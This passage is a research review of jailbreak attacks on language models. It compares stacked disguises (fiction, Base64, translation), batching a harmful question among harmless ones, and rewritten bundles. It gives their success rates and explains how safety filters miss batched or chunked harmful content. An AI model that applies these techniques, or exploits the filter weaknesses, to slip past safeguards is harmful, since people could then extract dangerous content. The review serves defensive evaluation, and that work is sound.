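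## Do combined attack techniques reinforce or cancel each other?

An attacker can disguise a harmful request instead of surrounding it with other tasks, and can stack several disguises, for example by putting the request into a story and then translating the story. In 2023, researchers reported large gains from such stacks, but in the most systematic test since then, Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs of techniques do no better than the stronger technique alone.

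### The combination attacks of 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the most carefully safety-trained models. They tried each attack once on each of 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing and labeled the answers by hand.

Three of the attacks combined several techniques. The smallest combined an instruction to open with a set phrase, a ban on the usual wording of refusals, and a request encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. The second added rules about style, and the largest also added rules about format. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

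| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 0 |
| Set opening phrase | 22 | 0 |
| Ban on refusal wording | 25 | 16 |
| Base64 | 34 | 38 |
| All three together | 56 | 66 |
| The three plus style rules | 69 | 84 |
| The above plus website content and format rules | 94 | 81 |

These were among the strongest attacks of their time. The only other attack that came close was a popular role-play prompt, which succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 but 0% on Claude. Wei and colleagues count that prompt as a combination too. On a larger set of 317 requests, the two larger combinations succeeded 86% to 93% of the time.

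It is less clear that the techniques reinforced each other, in the sense of achieving more together than the sum of their separate gains. If the three separate gains added up, the smallest stack would have reached 75% on GPT-4 and 53% on Claude. It reached 56% on GPT-4, which is lower, and 66% on Claude, which is higher by only four requests. The last additions to the stack helped a great deal on GPT-4 and not at all on Claude.

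The combined attacks failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't follow such complicated prompts. Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored 37 published jailbreaks by how useful the answers were, and most did much worse than their inventors had reported.

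A standard robustness test now includes combined attacks. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports safety scores on that test of 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model, so newer models can resist combined attacks far better.

### Testing every pair

Wei and colleagues designed their combinations of techniques by hand. Bugnot and colleagues instead tested simple chaining, trying all 132 ordered pairs of 12 common techniques on 520 requests from AdvBench. A language model carried out each rewrite. Their attacker doesn't adapt to the target model's answers, and the design implies one attempt per request.

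On their own, most of the techniques were weak. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Technique | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| False claims | 16.3 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Flawed arguments | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Role-play | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Worked examples | 7.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
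| Sentence completion | 6.7 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Translation | 6.2 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Cipher | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A pair of techniques counted as successful only if traces of both remained in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either technique alone. Automatic classifiers checked for the traces and were right about 92% of the time on 266 hand-labeled prompts. Bugnot and colleagues measured a pair's success rate only on prompts that kept traces of both techniques. For each model, they also discarded pairs with fewer such prompts than the median, to avoid relying on a handful of prompts. The median for DeepSeek was 134 out of 520.

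Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions. No pair consistently improved success on all three models. For instance, some pairs that ended with worked examples succeeded on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

Many of the apparent gains came from fictional framing. Adding it after a weak technique raised the success rate well above what the weak technique achieved alone, which looks like synergy if that is the only baseline. One table in Bugnot and colleagues' paper marks false claims followed by fiction as a gain on all three models. But fiction alone did better than these pairs, so the other technique was reducing its success rate. Putting fiction first generally lowered the rate further. The paper's discussion nevertheless cites fiction followed by false claims as an example of synergy, which seems to conflict with the results.

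### How one technique can undo another

The simplest kind of interference is overwriting. Suppose an attacker scrambles the spelling of the lemon cake question and then has a model paraphrase it. The paraphrase may restore normal spelling, removing the first disguise, or the model may misread the scrambled text and lose the question. In most pairs where scrambling came first, no prompt showed traces of both techniques. Techniques that change a prompt's argument rather than its spelling survived better. In pairs that included false claims, an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts showed traces of both techniques.

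A combined attack can still fail when both techniques survive. When Bugnot and colleagues combined the order to ignore earlier instructions with scrambling, translation, a cipher or a paraphrase, both techniques survived in an average of 338 prompts, but the attack success rate was only 0.76%.

Rewriting can also obscure the original request. A question about baking a lemon cake might become a scene about a baker, then a question about the baker's career. The model could answer that question, but the answer would not count as a success because Bugnot and colleagues require it to match the original request. They don't report how many failures were irrelevant answers and how many were refusals, so it is hard to tell how much of the interference comes from obscured requests and how much from the models' safety training.

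A third possibility is that adding a recognizable trick to a story triggers a refusal that the story alone would have avoided. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request when it was wrapped in a popular role-play prompt, probably because Anthropic had trained the model against such prompts. Such refusals would explain why fiction worked less well when combined with other techniques, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

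Finally, complicated disguises make the task itself harder. This effect seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. Combinations of techniques that fail today because they confuse the model may therefore work better on a more capable one, unless its safeguards have also improved.

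### How much does the 5% to 14% mean?

The figure partly reflects how Bugnot and colleagues counted. They discarded pairs below the median, which removes about half of them, so the result could not have been much above 50%. Roughly 10% to 28% of the remaining pairs succeeded.

The comparison between pairs and single techniques is also uneven, because the pair's rate covers only the prompts where both techniques survived, while the single rates cover all 520. The pair would look better than it is if the surviving prompts came from easier requests, and worse if they came from harder ones. Comparing all three rates on the same requests would remove this problem.

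Any improvement makes a pair "synergistic". On DeepSeek, two of the techniques each succeeded on 0.4% of requests. If both survived in 150 prompts, a single success would give the pair a rate of 0.7%, which is enough to qualify. A pair that includes fiction has to beat 63.1% on the same model, and 22 of the 132 pairs include fiction. Because the test is very easy for some pairs and very hard for others, the share that pass is a poor estimate of how often techniques meaningfully reinforce each other.

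Bugnot and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker would do better than their fixed pairs. Such an attacker would search for combinations that work, respond to refusals, and perhaps use more than two techniques. The 2023 stacks were designed more carefully. Their parts mostly don't rewrite one another, because the encoding changes the request while the other instructions concern the answer. That may be why the parts combined so well.

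The choice of models also limits how far the results apply. Bugnot and colleagues picked models that refuse plain harmful requests but are still vulnerable to some weak attacks, because interactions between attacks can't be measured on a model that blocks everything. Current models are much harder to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), even an automated search that adapted to the models' answers succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts. A pair of techniques that works on GPT-3.5 Turbo may be useless against current models.

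In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined three techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%), the best pair in five (71.4%), and all three together also in five. This looks like strong reinforcement that stops after two techniques, but the study covered only seven categories and tested only one technique alone. The other technique in the best pair might have achieved most of that pair's success by itself.

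In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack a small Italian model and labeled the techniques in 1,364 conversations. The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. The stronger of the two succeeded in 31.1% of the combined attacks that used it, so adding this particular second technique had no visible benefit. However, the students chose their own techniques and targets, and 20 conversations are too few to detect a modest effect.

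### A game between attacker and defender

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from theory that combining techniques should favor the attacker. In their model, an attacker hides a harmful intent behind one or more "skills", such as metaphor, poetry or technical jargon. The defender has a limited budget for learning to detect each combination of intent and skills. The attacker knows where detection is weakest and always attacks there.

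The number of combinations grows quickly. With 10 skills there are 10 ways to choose one, 45 ways to choose two and 120 ways to choose three. If learning to detect one combination gives no protection against any other, the defender's best strategy is to concentrate on the most common intent and spread the budget evenly over all its combinations. The attacker's expected success is then

1 − (*c* / *N*) × *p*,

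where *c* is the defender's budget, *N* is the number of skill combinations and *p* is the probability of the most common intent.

Suppose the only forbidden intent is baking a lemon cake, so *p* is 1, and the budget is 5. An attacker who uses one skill at a time succeeds 50% of the time (1 − 5/10). The rate rises to 89% with pairs of skills and to 96% with triples.

Most of this result comes from the assumptions. The basic model assumes that a defender who learns to recognize harmful requests in poems and in metaphors is no better at recognizing one in a poem full of metaphors. It also assumes that every attack that escapes detection is fully useful to the attacker, which is doubtful because rewriting techniques interfere with each other. Wu and colleagues' simulations converge on the formula, but they rely on the same assumptions.

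A more realistic version relaxes both assumptions by letting detection skills partly transfer and making answers less useful as the attacker adds skills. If usefulness eventually falls toward zero, some finite number of skills must be best for the attacker. The proof doesn't determine that number, which could be one.

Their experiments suggest that a wider choice of skills matters more than stacking them. Using 100 requests from JailbreakBench, they first probed each model with five prompts per combination of request and skill to find the weak points. They then sent 20 prompts per request using the skills that had worked best. Their main score is the share of these responses that passed a safety filter and gave the attacker at least slight help. It is an average over the 20 attempts, not a count of requests with at least one success. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these results:

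| Skills in each prompt | Skills to choose from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 |

Increasing the choice from two skills to ten raised the score by 25 points, with only one skill used at a time. Using two at once added only 5 more points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Even that gain might come from wider choice rather than from combining skills, since ten skills form 45 pairs. The answers that counted toward the score were only modestly helpful. Calculated from the published averages, their mean helpfulness was about 2.6 on a five-point scale with one skill and 2.5 with two.

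Newer models did not resist single skills much better. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.41, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues report no scores for pairs of skills on these newer models, so their evidence that combining skills helps comes from one older model.

The theory also suggests that a defender could mislead the attacker by answering some attacks with harmless, useless text, so that the attacker mistakes a well-defended combination for a weak point. The defender would then need to guard only that combination, however many others exist. Wu and colleagues simulated a successful deception by making the attack use the skills that had performed worst during probing. This cut the attack's score by 40% to 71% on the four main models, but the experiment did not test whether a defender could actually deceive an attacker. The result also confirms how much the choice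 of skill matters. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score with one skill per prompt fell from 0.45 to about 0.13.

### Why bundling had larger effects

Most pairs of rewriting techniques worked no better than the stronger technique alone. This is compatible with the tests by Kim and colleagues, in which adding harmless math problems raised the success rate from almost zero to more than half.

Rewriting techniques can cancel each other partly because they all work on the same text, so each can damage what the previous one did. In a list of questions, the harmful question keeps its exact wording however many others surround it. The harmful document also stays unchanged when a user asks Llama 2 to summarize it and then judge its sentiment, which may be why that pair of tasks usually worked better than either one alone. Bundles can lose this advantage when another model blends the tasks into one request,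 as in the experiments where target preservation fell.

The studies also use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared a batch with a plain harmful question, which the models almost always refused, while Bugnot and colleagues compared a pair with the better of its two attacks. Suppose fiction combined with another technique succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo. That would look like a large improvement over a plain request, but it would be interference compared with fiction alone, which succeeded 46.6% of the time. A study of batches and a study of pairs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about attacks with the same success rate.

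The number of attempts widens the gap further. Tian and Tandon's highest success rates for bundles allow up to 101 attempts, whereas a pair of rewriting techniques apparently got one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reached a 50% success rate under a fairly strict judge just by sampling 100 answers to each unchanged request.

An attacker with many attempts can also use different techniques one after another instead of stacking them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that different attack templates succeed on different requests, so a set of templates covers more requests than the best one. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-4o, where the best single jailbreak had an average usefulness score of 0.74 out of 1, but picking the best of all 37 for each request gave 0.95. Techniques that fail when combined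 in one prompt can still complement each other across several, so a low rate of synergy between pairs gives a developer little protection if users can keep trying.

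## How do compositional attacks compare with single-prompt jailbreaks?

Kim and colleagues compared their batch of questions with seven published jailbreaks, using the same six models, requests and judges. A batch is also a single prompt, so the test mainly compares placing a harmful request among other questions with disguising it or putting other text before it. The batch had the highest average attack success rate but came first on only three of the six models.

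### Eight attacks on six models

*CodeChameleon* (2024) encrypts the request so that the model has trouble recognizing its intent. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024) disguises it by reversing text. Task concurrency, the attack from *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents*, interleaves the words of a harmful and a harmless task, so it is compositional too. The Working Memory Attack embeds the request in demanding computational tasks. The in-context attack supplies 12 worked examples, many-shot jailbreaking supplies 128, and NINJA surrounds the request with a long text.

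The table gives attack success rates in percent, apparently with one attempt per request. The last column is the six-model average on StrongREJECT, and the other columns cover JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.3 Chat | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average | StrongREJECT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
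| Batch of questions | 55 | 65 | 82 | 52 | 66 | 53 | 62.2 | 66.6 |
| CodeChameleon | 61 | 62 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 85 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Task concurrency | 88 | 0 | 86 | 3 | 34 | 42 | 42.2 | 34.0 |
| FlipAttack | 60 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| NINJA | 40 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| Working Memory Attack | 9 | 13 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Many-shot | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
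| In-context attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The batch won clearly only on GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lost by a wide margin to CodeChameleon on Gemini 3 Flash (53% to 85%) and to task concurrency on Llama 3.1 (55% to 88%). With 100 requests, its narrow loss on Qwen3 and narrow win on Phi-4 could both be due to chance, although each model had the same winner on the 313 StrongREJECT requests.

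An attacker who knows the target model can choose the rival attack that works best on it. Doing this for each model gives an average success rate of 62.8% on JailbreakBench, about the same as the batch. The batch is more consistent across models, however, with a lowest rate of 52%, whereas CodeChameleon fell to 12% and task concurrency to zero. The zero was on Phi-4, and Kim and colleagues don't report whether the model refused or failed to separate the two tasks.

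They also tuned the batch attack more than its rivals, adjusting the harmful question's position in the batch for each model while running each rival in a single configuration. Using their published averages across positions for Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 would lower the batch attack's overall average from 62.2% to about 54%, close to CodeChameleon's 51.3%.

The batch may also have done better because it was new. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that FlipAttack had an average success rate of about 79% across eight models, with one query per request. By April 2026, it failed completely on Phi-4, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers may have trained newer models to resist it, though the two studies also used different models and may have judged success differently. But publishing an attack doesn't guarantee a fix. CodeChameleon came out eight months before FlipAttack and still had the highest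 success rate on Gemini 3 Flash.

### Stronger rivals and deployed systems

The seven methods compared with the batch are all fixed, so they don't search for a wording that works or adapt after a refusal. When Souly and colleagues compared 37 jailbreaks in 2024, the most effective ones used one language model to attack another. In PAIR, for instance, the attacking model rewrites the request repeatedly until the target gives a useful answer. In PAP, it tries persuasion techniques, such as misrepresentation and appeals to logic. The test included no attacks of this kind, so the batch's first place shows only that it beat seven fixed methods on average.

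Kim and colleagues tested the commercial models through their APIs with default settings. A finished product may add its own instructions and separate input and output filters, so the success rates don't show how many of the harmful answers would have reached its users.

### Access, attempts and visible intent

Attacks that rank similarly can require very different things from the attacker. The settings below for PAIR and the optimized string come from Nguyen and colleagues.

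| Attack | What the attacker needs | Responses from the target model per request | Is the harmful content visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of questions | One prompt | Apparently 1 | Yes, word for word |
| Bundle rewritten by a model | A second model to write the prompts | Up to 101 | Partly, since rewriting can soften it |
| Two document tasks before the target task | The harmful document and a three-message conversation | 3 | Yes, the full document |
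| FlipAttack | A fixed way of reversing text | 1 | Only after decoding |
| PAIR | Other models to rewrite prompts and judge answers | Up to 9 | Depends on the rewrite |
| Optimized character string | The model's internals and heavy computation | 1, after a search over up to 128,000 strings | Yes, next to the string |

A batch attack requires no access to the model's internals and no second model. FlipAttack is about as simple. Attackers also need less skill once someone has published a tool. Kim and colleagues, for example, ran all seven rival attacks with code that the inventors had released.

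The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction with one that keeps rephrasing it. The fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and the rephrasing attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When they allowed both attacks up to five responses, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack's fell to 16%. They also cut the rephrasing attack from five starting points to one, so the smaller number of responses may not explain the whole drop.

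The success rates in the two studies of bundles are also hard to compare, because the studies seem to have allowed different numbers of attempts. Both attacked Qwen3-8B with requests from JailbreakBench. Tian and Tandon report a success rate of 97% within 101 attempts, and Kim and colleagues report 82%, apparently with one. An attack that worked 3.4% of the time would reach 97% over 101 independent attempts, so Kim and colleagues' attack is probably stronger, though the two studies used different judges.

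Disguises and bundles also differ in how they hide the attacker's intent. Encrypted or reversed text is hard to read until someone decodes it, but it looks odd. In a batch, the harmful question stays in plain language. Tian and Tandon treat concealment in a bundle as a matter of averages. A safety classifier estimates the probability that each task is harmful, and the score of a bundle with *k* tasks is the mean:

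*r* = (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₖ) / *k*.

One request scores 0.9975 alone, 0.4988 with one auxiliary task and 0.2499 with three. The benchmark is the average score for a mix of tasks in which one in ten is a harmful target, which is about 0.10. Matching it would take a median of nearly nine auxiliary tasks, more than the five tested. The formula describes how bundling hides a harmful task from an observer who gives the whole bundle a single score, but bundling doesn't hide the task from someone who reads the tasks one at a time.

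### How useful are the answers?

An attacker wants information, and a model can fail to provide it without refusing. One earlier paper claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT benchmark therefore scores each answer for how specific and how convincing it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

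score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so refusals score zero, as do answers with no specific or convincing content.

To check the method, five people rated 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the ratings by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT scores were off by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order (a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT).

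Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they tested 50 requests on each of three small open models. The table shows results for five of their eight attacks, averaged over the models. A request counts as a success if any of the allowed responses passes.

| Attack | Responses allowed | No refusal phrase (%) | Success by StrongREJECT criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 4 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
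| PAIR | 9 | 91.3 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rephrasing | 25 | 88.0 | 22.7 |
| Layered fiction | 1 | 66.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0 | 52.7 |

The translation attack ranked strongest of the eight attacks by the first measure and weakest by the second. In 31 of its 50 final answers, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues had not separately validated the model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria, but its judgments of success largely matched their informal reading of answers in a related experiment.

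Kim and colleagues used a better measure than a phrase search. They gave three guard models the original question with each answer, and the majority vote agreed with GPT-5.3 on 94% of the answers they checked. But the guard models only labeled each answer as harmful or not, even for the StrongREJECT questions, so three vague steps and a complete set of instructions would each count as one success.

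A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues tested their 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. Neither test involved overcoming a refusal, so any loss of quality came from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology or math questions, then jailbroke them and compared their accuracy with that of the original model:

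jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. On school math problems, PAIR imposed a jailbreak tax of up to 91% on Llama 3.1 70B, which means accuracy fell from 93.9% to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking largely preserved accuracy but got an answer to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

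They also tested a developer's built-in safeguards. They reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy under the various jailbreaks dropped by as much as 26%. The baseline was a set of problems reworded to mention things like unicorns, so strange wording alone can't explain the drop.

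Larger Llama models lost no less capability than smaller ones when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that stronger Claude models, by contrast, generally lost less. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting outperformed a non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

Differences between the attacks may explain much of this disagreement. In PAIR, another model rewrites the prompt and may garble the question before the target sees it, and a more capable target can't undo that. The jailbreaks in the Claude study are fixed templates, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. Better models decode ciphers better, so their performance drops less. That study also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which makes the drops look smaller.

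By this reasoning, a plain batch should preserve answer quality fairly well, since the model has nothing to decode. Template attacks without ciphers reduced the performance of Claude models above Haiku 4.5 by less than 10%, and batching barely changed GPT-5.3's accuracy on harmless math. However, jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more, and a batch adds several hundred words. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to refuse biology questions, putting one of them in a batch and checking the answer.

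Bundles are more likely to lose quality when another model rewrites them. In one example from Tian and Tandon, the original request was for ways to bypass plagiarism detection software. The rewritten version comes from someone worried about the originality of a research paper. The answer includes ordinary advice on paraphrasing, such as changing the sentence structure, and the classifier counted it as a successful jailbreak.

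### Do document tasks belong in the same ranking?

After two preparatory tasks, Llama 2 translated harmful text at rates of 37% to 61%. These rates are not directly comparable to CodeChameleon's similar average, because they measure how often the model processed text that the attacker had supplied.

Scoring translations by the StrongREJECT criteria could overstate what the attacker gained. A faithful translation of detailed instructions is specific and convincing, so it could score close to 1 even if the attacker already had every detail. A fair comparison would count only what the model's output added. A sentiment label might add almost nothing, while a continuation that fills in missing steps could add as much as a direct answer.

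Document tasks therefore need a separate ranking, unless the last task asks for something the attacker doesn't have. If the chain ended with a plain harmful question, such as one from JailbreakBench, its success rate could be compared fairly with the others. Multi-step work can lead a model to write harmful content itself. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) report that coding agents gave unsafe answers in 8 of 816 cases in direct chat, but in all 816 when the same requests arose during a multi-step programming workflow.

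### Do the results apply to newer models?

Newer models have since replaced the commercial models in the comparison, and results from April 2026 can't show whether a batch still works on them. Kim and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the companies have had a chance to train against it. Judging by the histories of FlipAttack and CodeChameleon, a fix is possible but not certain.

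A model can resist older attacks and still be vulnerable to batched requests. GPT-5.3 gave no harmful answers on JailbreakBench under five of the seven rival attacks, yet it answered 52% of the same requests in a batch. An automated search had a low success rate against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but this is little evidence that they resist batches unless the search included them. Rerunning the batch test on the new models, with the harmful question in each position and every answer graded for completeness, would show whether the weakness remains and how much an attacker could gain from it.

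## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Retraining two small open models on batches of questions almost eliminated the batch attack. The filters that researchers tested missed most of the harmful questions in large batches, partly because filters give a whole prompt a single score.

### Scoring the whole or the parts

In Tian and Tandon's averaging model, adding three harmless tasks lowers a bundle's score from 0.9975 to about 0.25, although the highest score in the bundle stays at 0.9975. Tian and Tandon assume that the user wants only one of the tasks and that each is equally likely to be the one.

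The assumption doesn't suit a safety filter, because a model that complies will answer every task in the bundle, not one picked at random. The filter needs to detect whether any task is harmful, so it should score each task separately and act on the highest score. Adding harmless tasks can't lower that score.

These averages were calculated without testing a filter. Tian and Tandon scored the tasks one at a time and sent every finished query to the models unfiltered. Kim and colleagues tested real filters on batches, using Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. The table gives the percentage of harmful inputs that each one detected.

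| Input | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 92 | 69 | 37 |
| Batch of 3 | 63 | 57 | 22 |
| Batch of 5 | 46 | 50 | 19 |
| Batch of 7 | 34 | 49 | 18 |
| Batch of 9 | 27 | 43 | 19 |

Llama Guard 4, the filter that did best on single questions, lost the most on batches. If it averaged the questions' scores, as the averaging model assumes, and flagged anything above 0.5, it would miss nearly every batch of one harmful and two harmless questions, because those scores average about 0.33. But it caught 63% of these batches. Real filters seem to fall somewhere between taking the average and taking the maximum.

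Checking each question separately should bring detection back to the rates in the first row, as long as the filter can identify where each question begins and ends. That would be a large gain for Llama Guard 4, but Azure's service would still miss almost two-thirds of the harmful questions.

Kim and colleagues also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The filter doesn't work here because a batch is ordinary prose, unlike the strings of odd characters from automated searches, which such filters can catch. Average perplexity was 26.9 for a harmful question alone and 6.9 for a batch of nine, lower than the 10.1 for plain math problems.

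Filters can check answers as well as questions. Kim and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 as one of their judges, giving it the model's response and the original harmful question instead of the whole batch prompt. It flagged about 90% of the responses that GPT-5.3 labeled harmful, and GPT-5.3 labeled about 92% of the flagged responses harmful. This is indirect evidence for checking items separately. But the researchers knew which question was harmful. A deployed filter wouldn't, so it would have to pair the response with every question in turn.

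### When the parts are hard to separate

A filter can easily split a numbered list, but when another model has blended the tasks into one request, the filter has to identify the separate tasks before scoring them, and it may get this wrong. Tian and Tandon point out that the wording can also change how harmful a bundle appears. Connecting the tasks may make the harmful one less prominent, or it may make the overall purpose easier to recognize. They did not measure how often each happens.

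Long documents raise a similar problem, and Chu and colleagues tested a crude solution. They took 94 hateful texts, surrounded each with harmless news articles and asked models to translate the result. A filter checked the input either as a whole or in chunks of up to 300 words. The table shows the percentage of texts that got past the filter and led GPT-5.2 to produce a harmful translation.

| Filter | Hateful text alone | With news, checked whole | With news, checked in chunks |
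|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3 | 89.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 95.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 75.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Chunking recovered most of what the Llama Guard filters had lost, although a fixed limit of 300 words can still leave hateful and harmless text in the same chunk. OpenAI's service looks much stronger here than in the tests on batches, but Chu and colleagues had used it to decide which texts were harmful enough to include. It was therefore bound to catch those texts when they appeared alone, and it had an advantage in the other two columns.

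Checking each request separately fails when no single request is harmful. Suppose again that lemon cake recipes are forbidden. A user could ask how to zest a lemon, how to cream butter with sugar and how long a sponge takes to bake, and no single question would break the rule. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured how well Llama Guard 3 could tell the pieces of forbidden questions from the pieces of permitted ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts.

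A defender can judge related questions together, whereas for a batch it works better to judge each item separately. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) tested filters that retrieve related questions and judge them as a group. A filter with 14 billion parameters raised fewer false alarms than filters with 8 billion, but it missed more of the harmful intentions. A thorough system would need to check both the individual items and the whole, and each additional check could block something harmless.

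Extra checks cause false alarms, and it is easy to underestimate how many. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one question in 11% of harmless batches of twelve (1 − 0.99¹²). Under the same assumption, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per chunk would flag 39% of harmless 30,000-word documents split into 100 chunks. The results from Chu and colleagues cover only harmful texts, so they don't show how often a real filter would flag harmless ones.

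The cost of false alarms depends on how the service responds to them. In this example, rejecting the whole batch blocks 11% of harmless batches, while withholding only the flagged question blocks 1% of the questions. Withholding works less well for one chunk of a document, because a translation that is missing a section may be useless.

For documents, a filter must also account for what the user wants done with the text. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) reports that existing filters raise false alarms on legitimate analysis because they don't distinguish between creating content and transforming it. Its proposed system first classifies the type of task. When asked to translate a bomb-making guide, the system still evaluates the text itself, because the translation would be harmful even though the model adds nothing new.

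### Telling the model to check first

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort. Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate the 94 hateful texts, with and without an instruction to check the text for safety first. With the check, five of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo, gave harmful translations for fewer than 5% of the texts. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went from translating all of them to translating 27.7%. The models' actions matched their stated judgments more than 93% of the time, so they nearly always refused to translate a text they had declared harmful.

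However, the experiment included no harmless texts, so a model that became suspicious of everything would have done just as well.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, examined this problem directly. They gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, then

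*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A lower *c* means only that it refuses more readily.

Instructions mostly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 under instructions to prioritize answering and 0.302 under instructions to prioritize refusing unsafe requests. It was lower under the refusal instructions in all 13 models. The effect on *d*′ was smaller and varied by model. More precise instructions also increased refusals but did not reliably make them more accurate.

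For example, if the instruction lowered *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 in a model whose *d*′ stayed at 2.4, the model would refuse 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and almost 7% of harmless requests instead of 4%.

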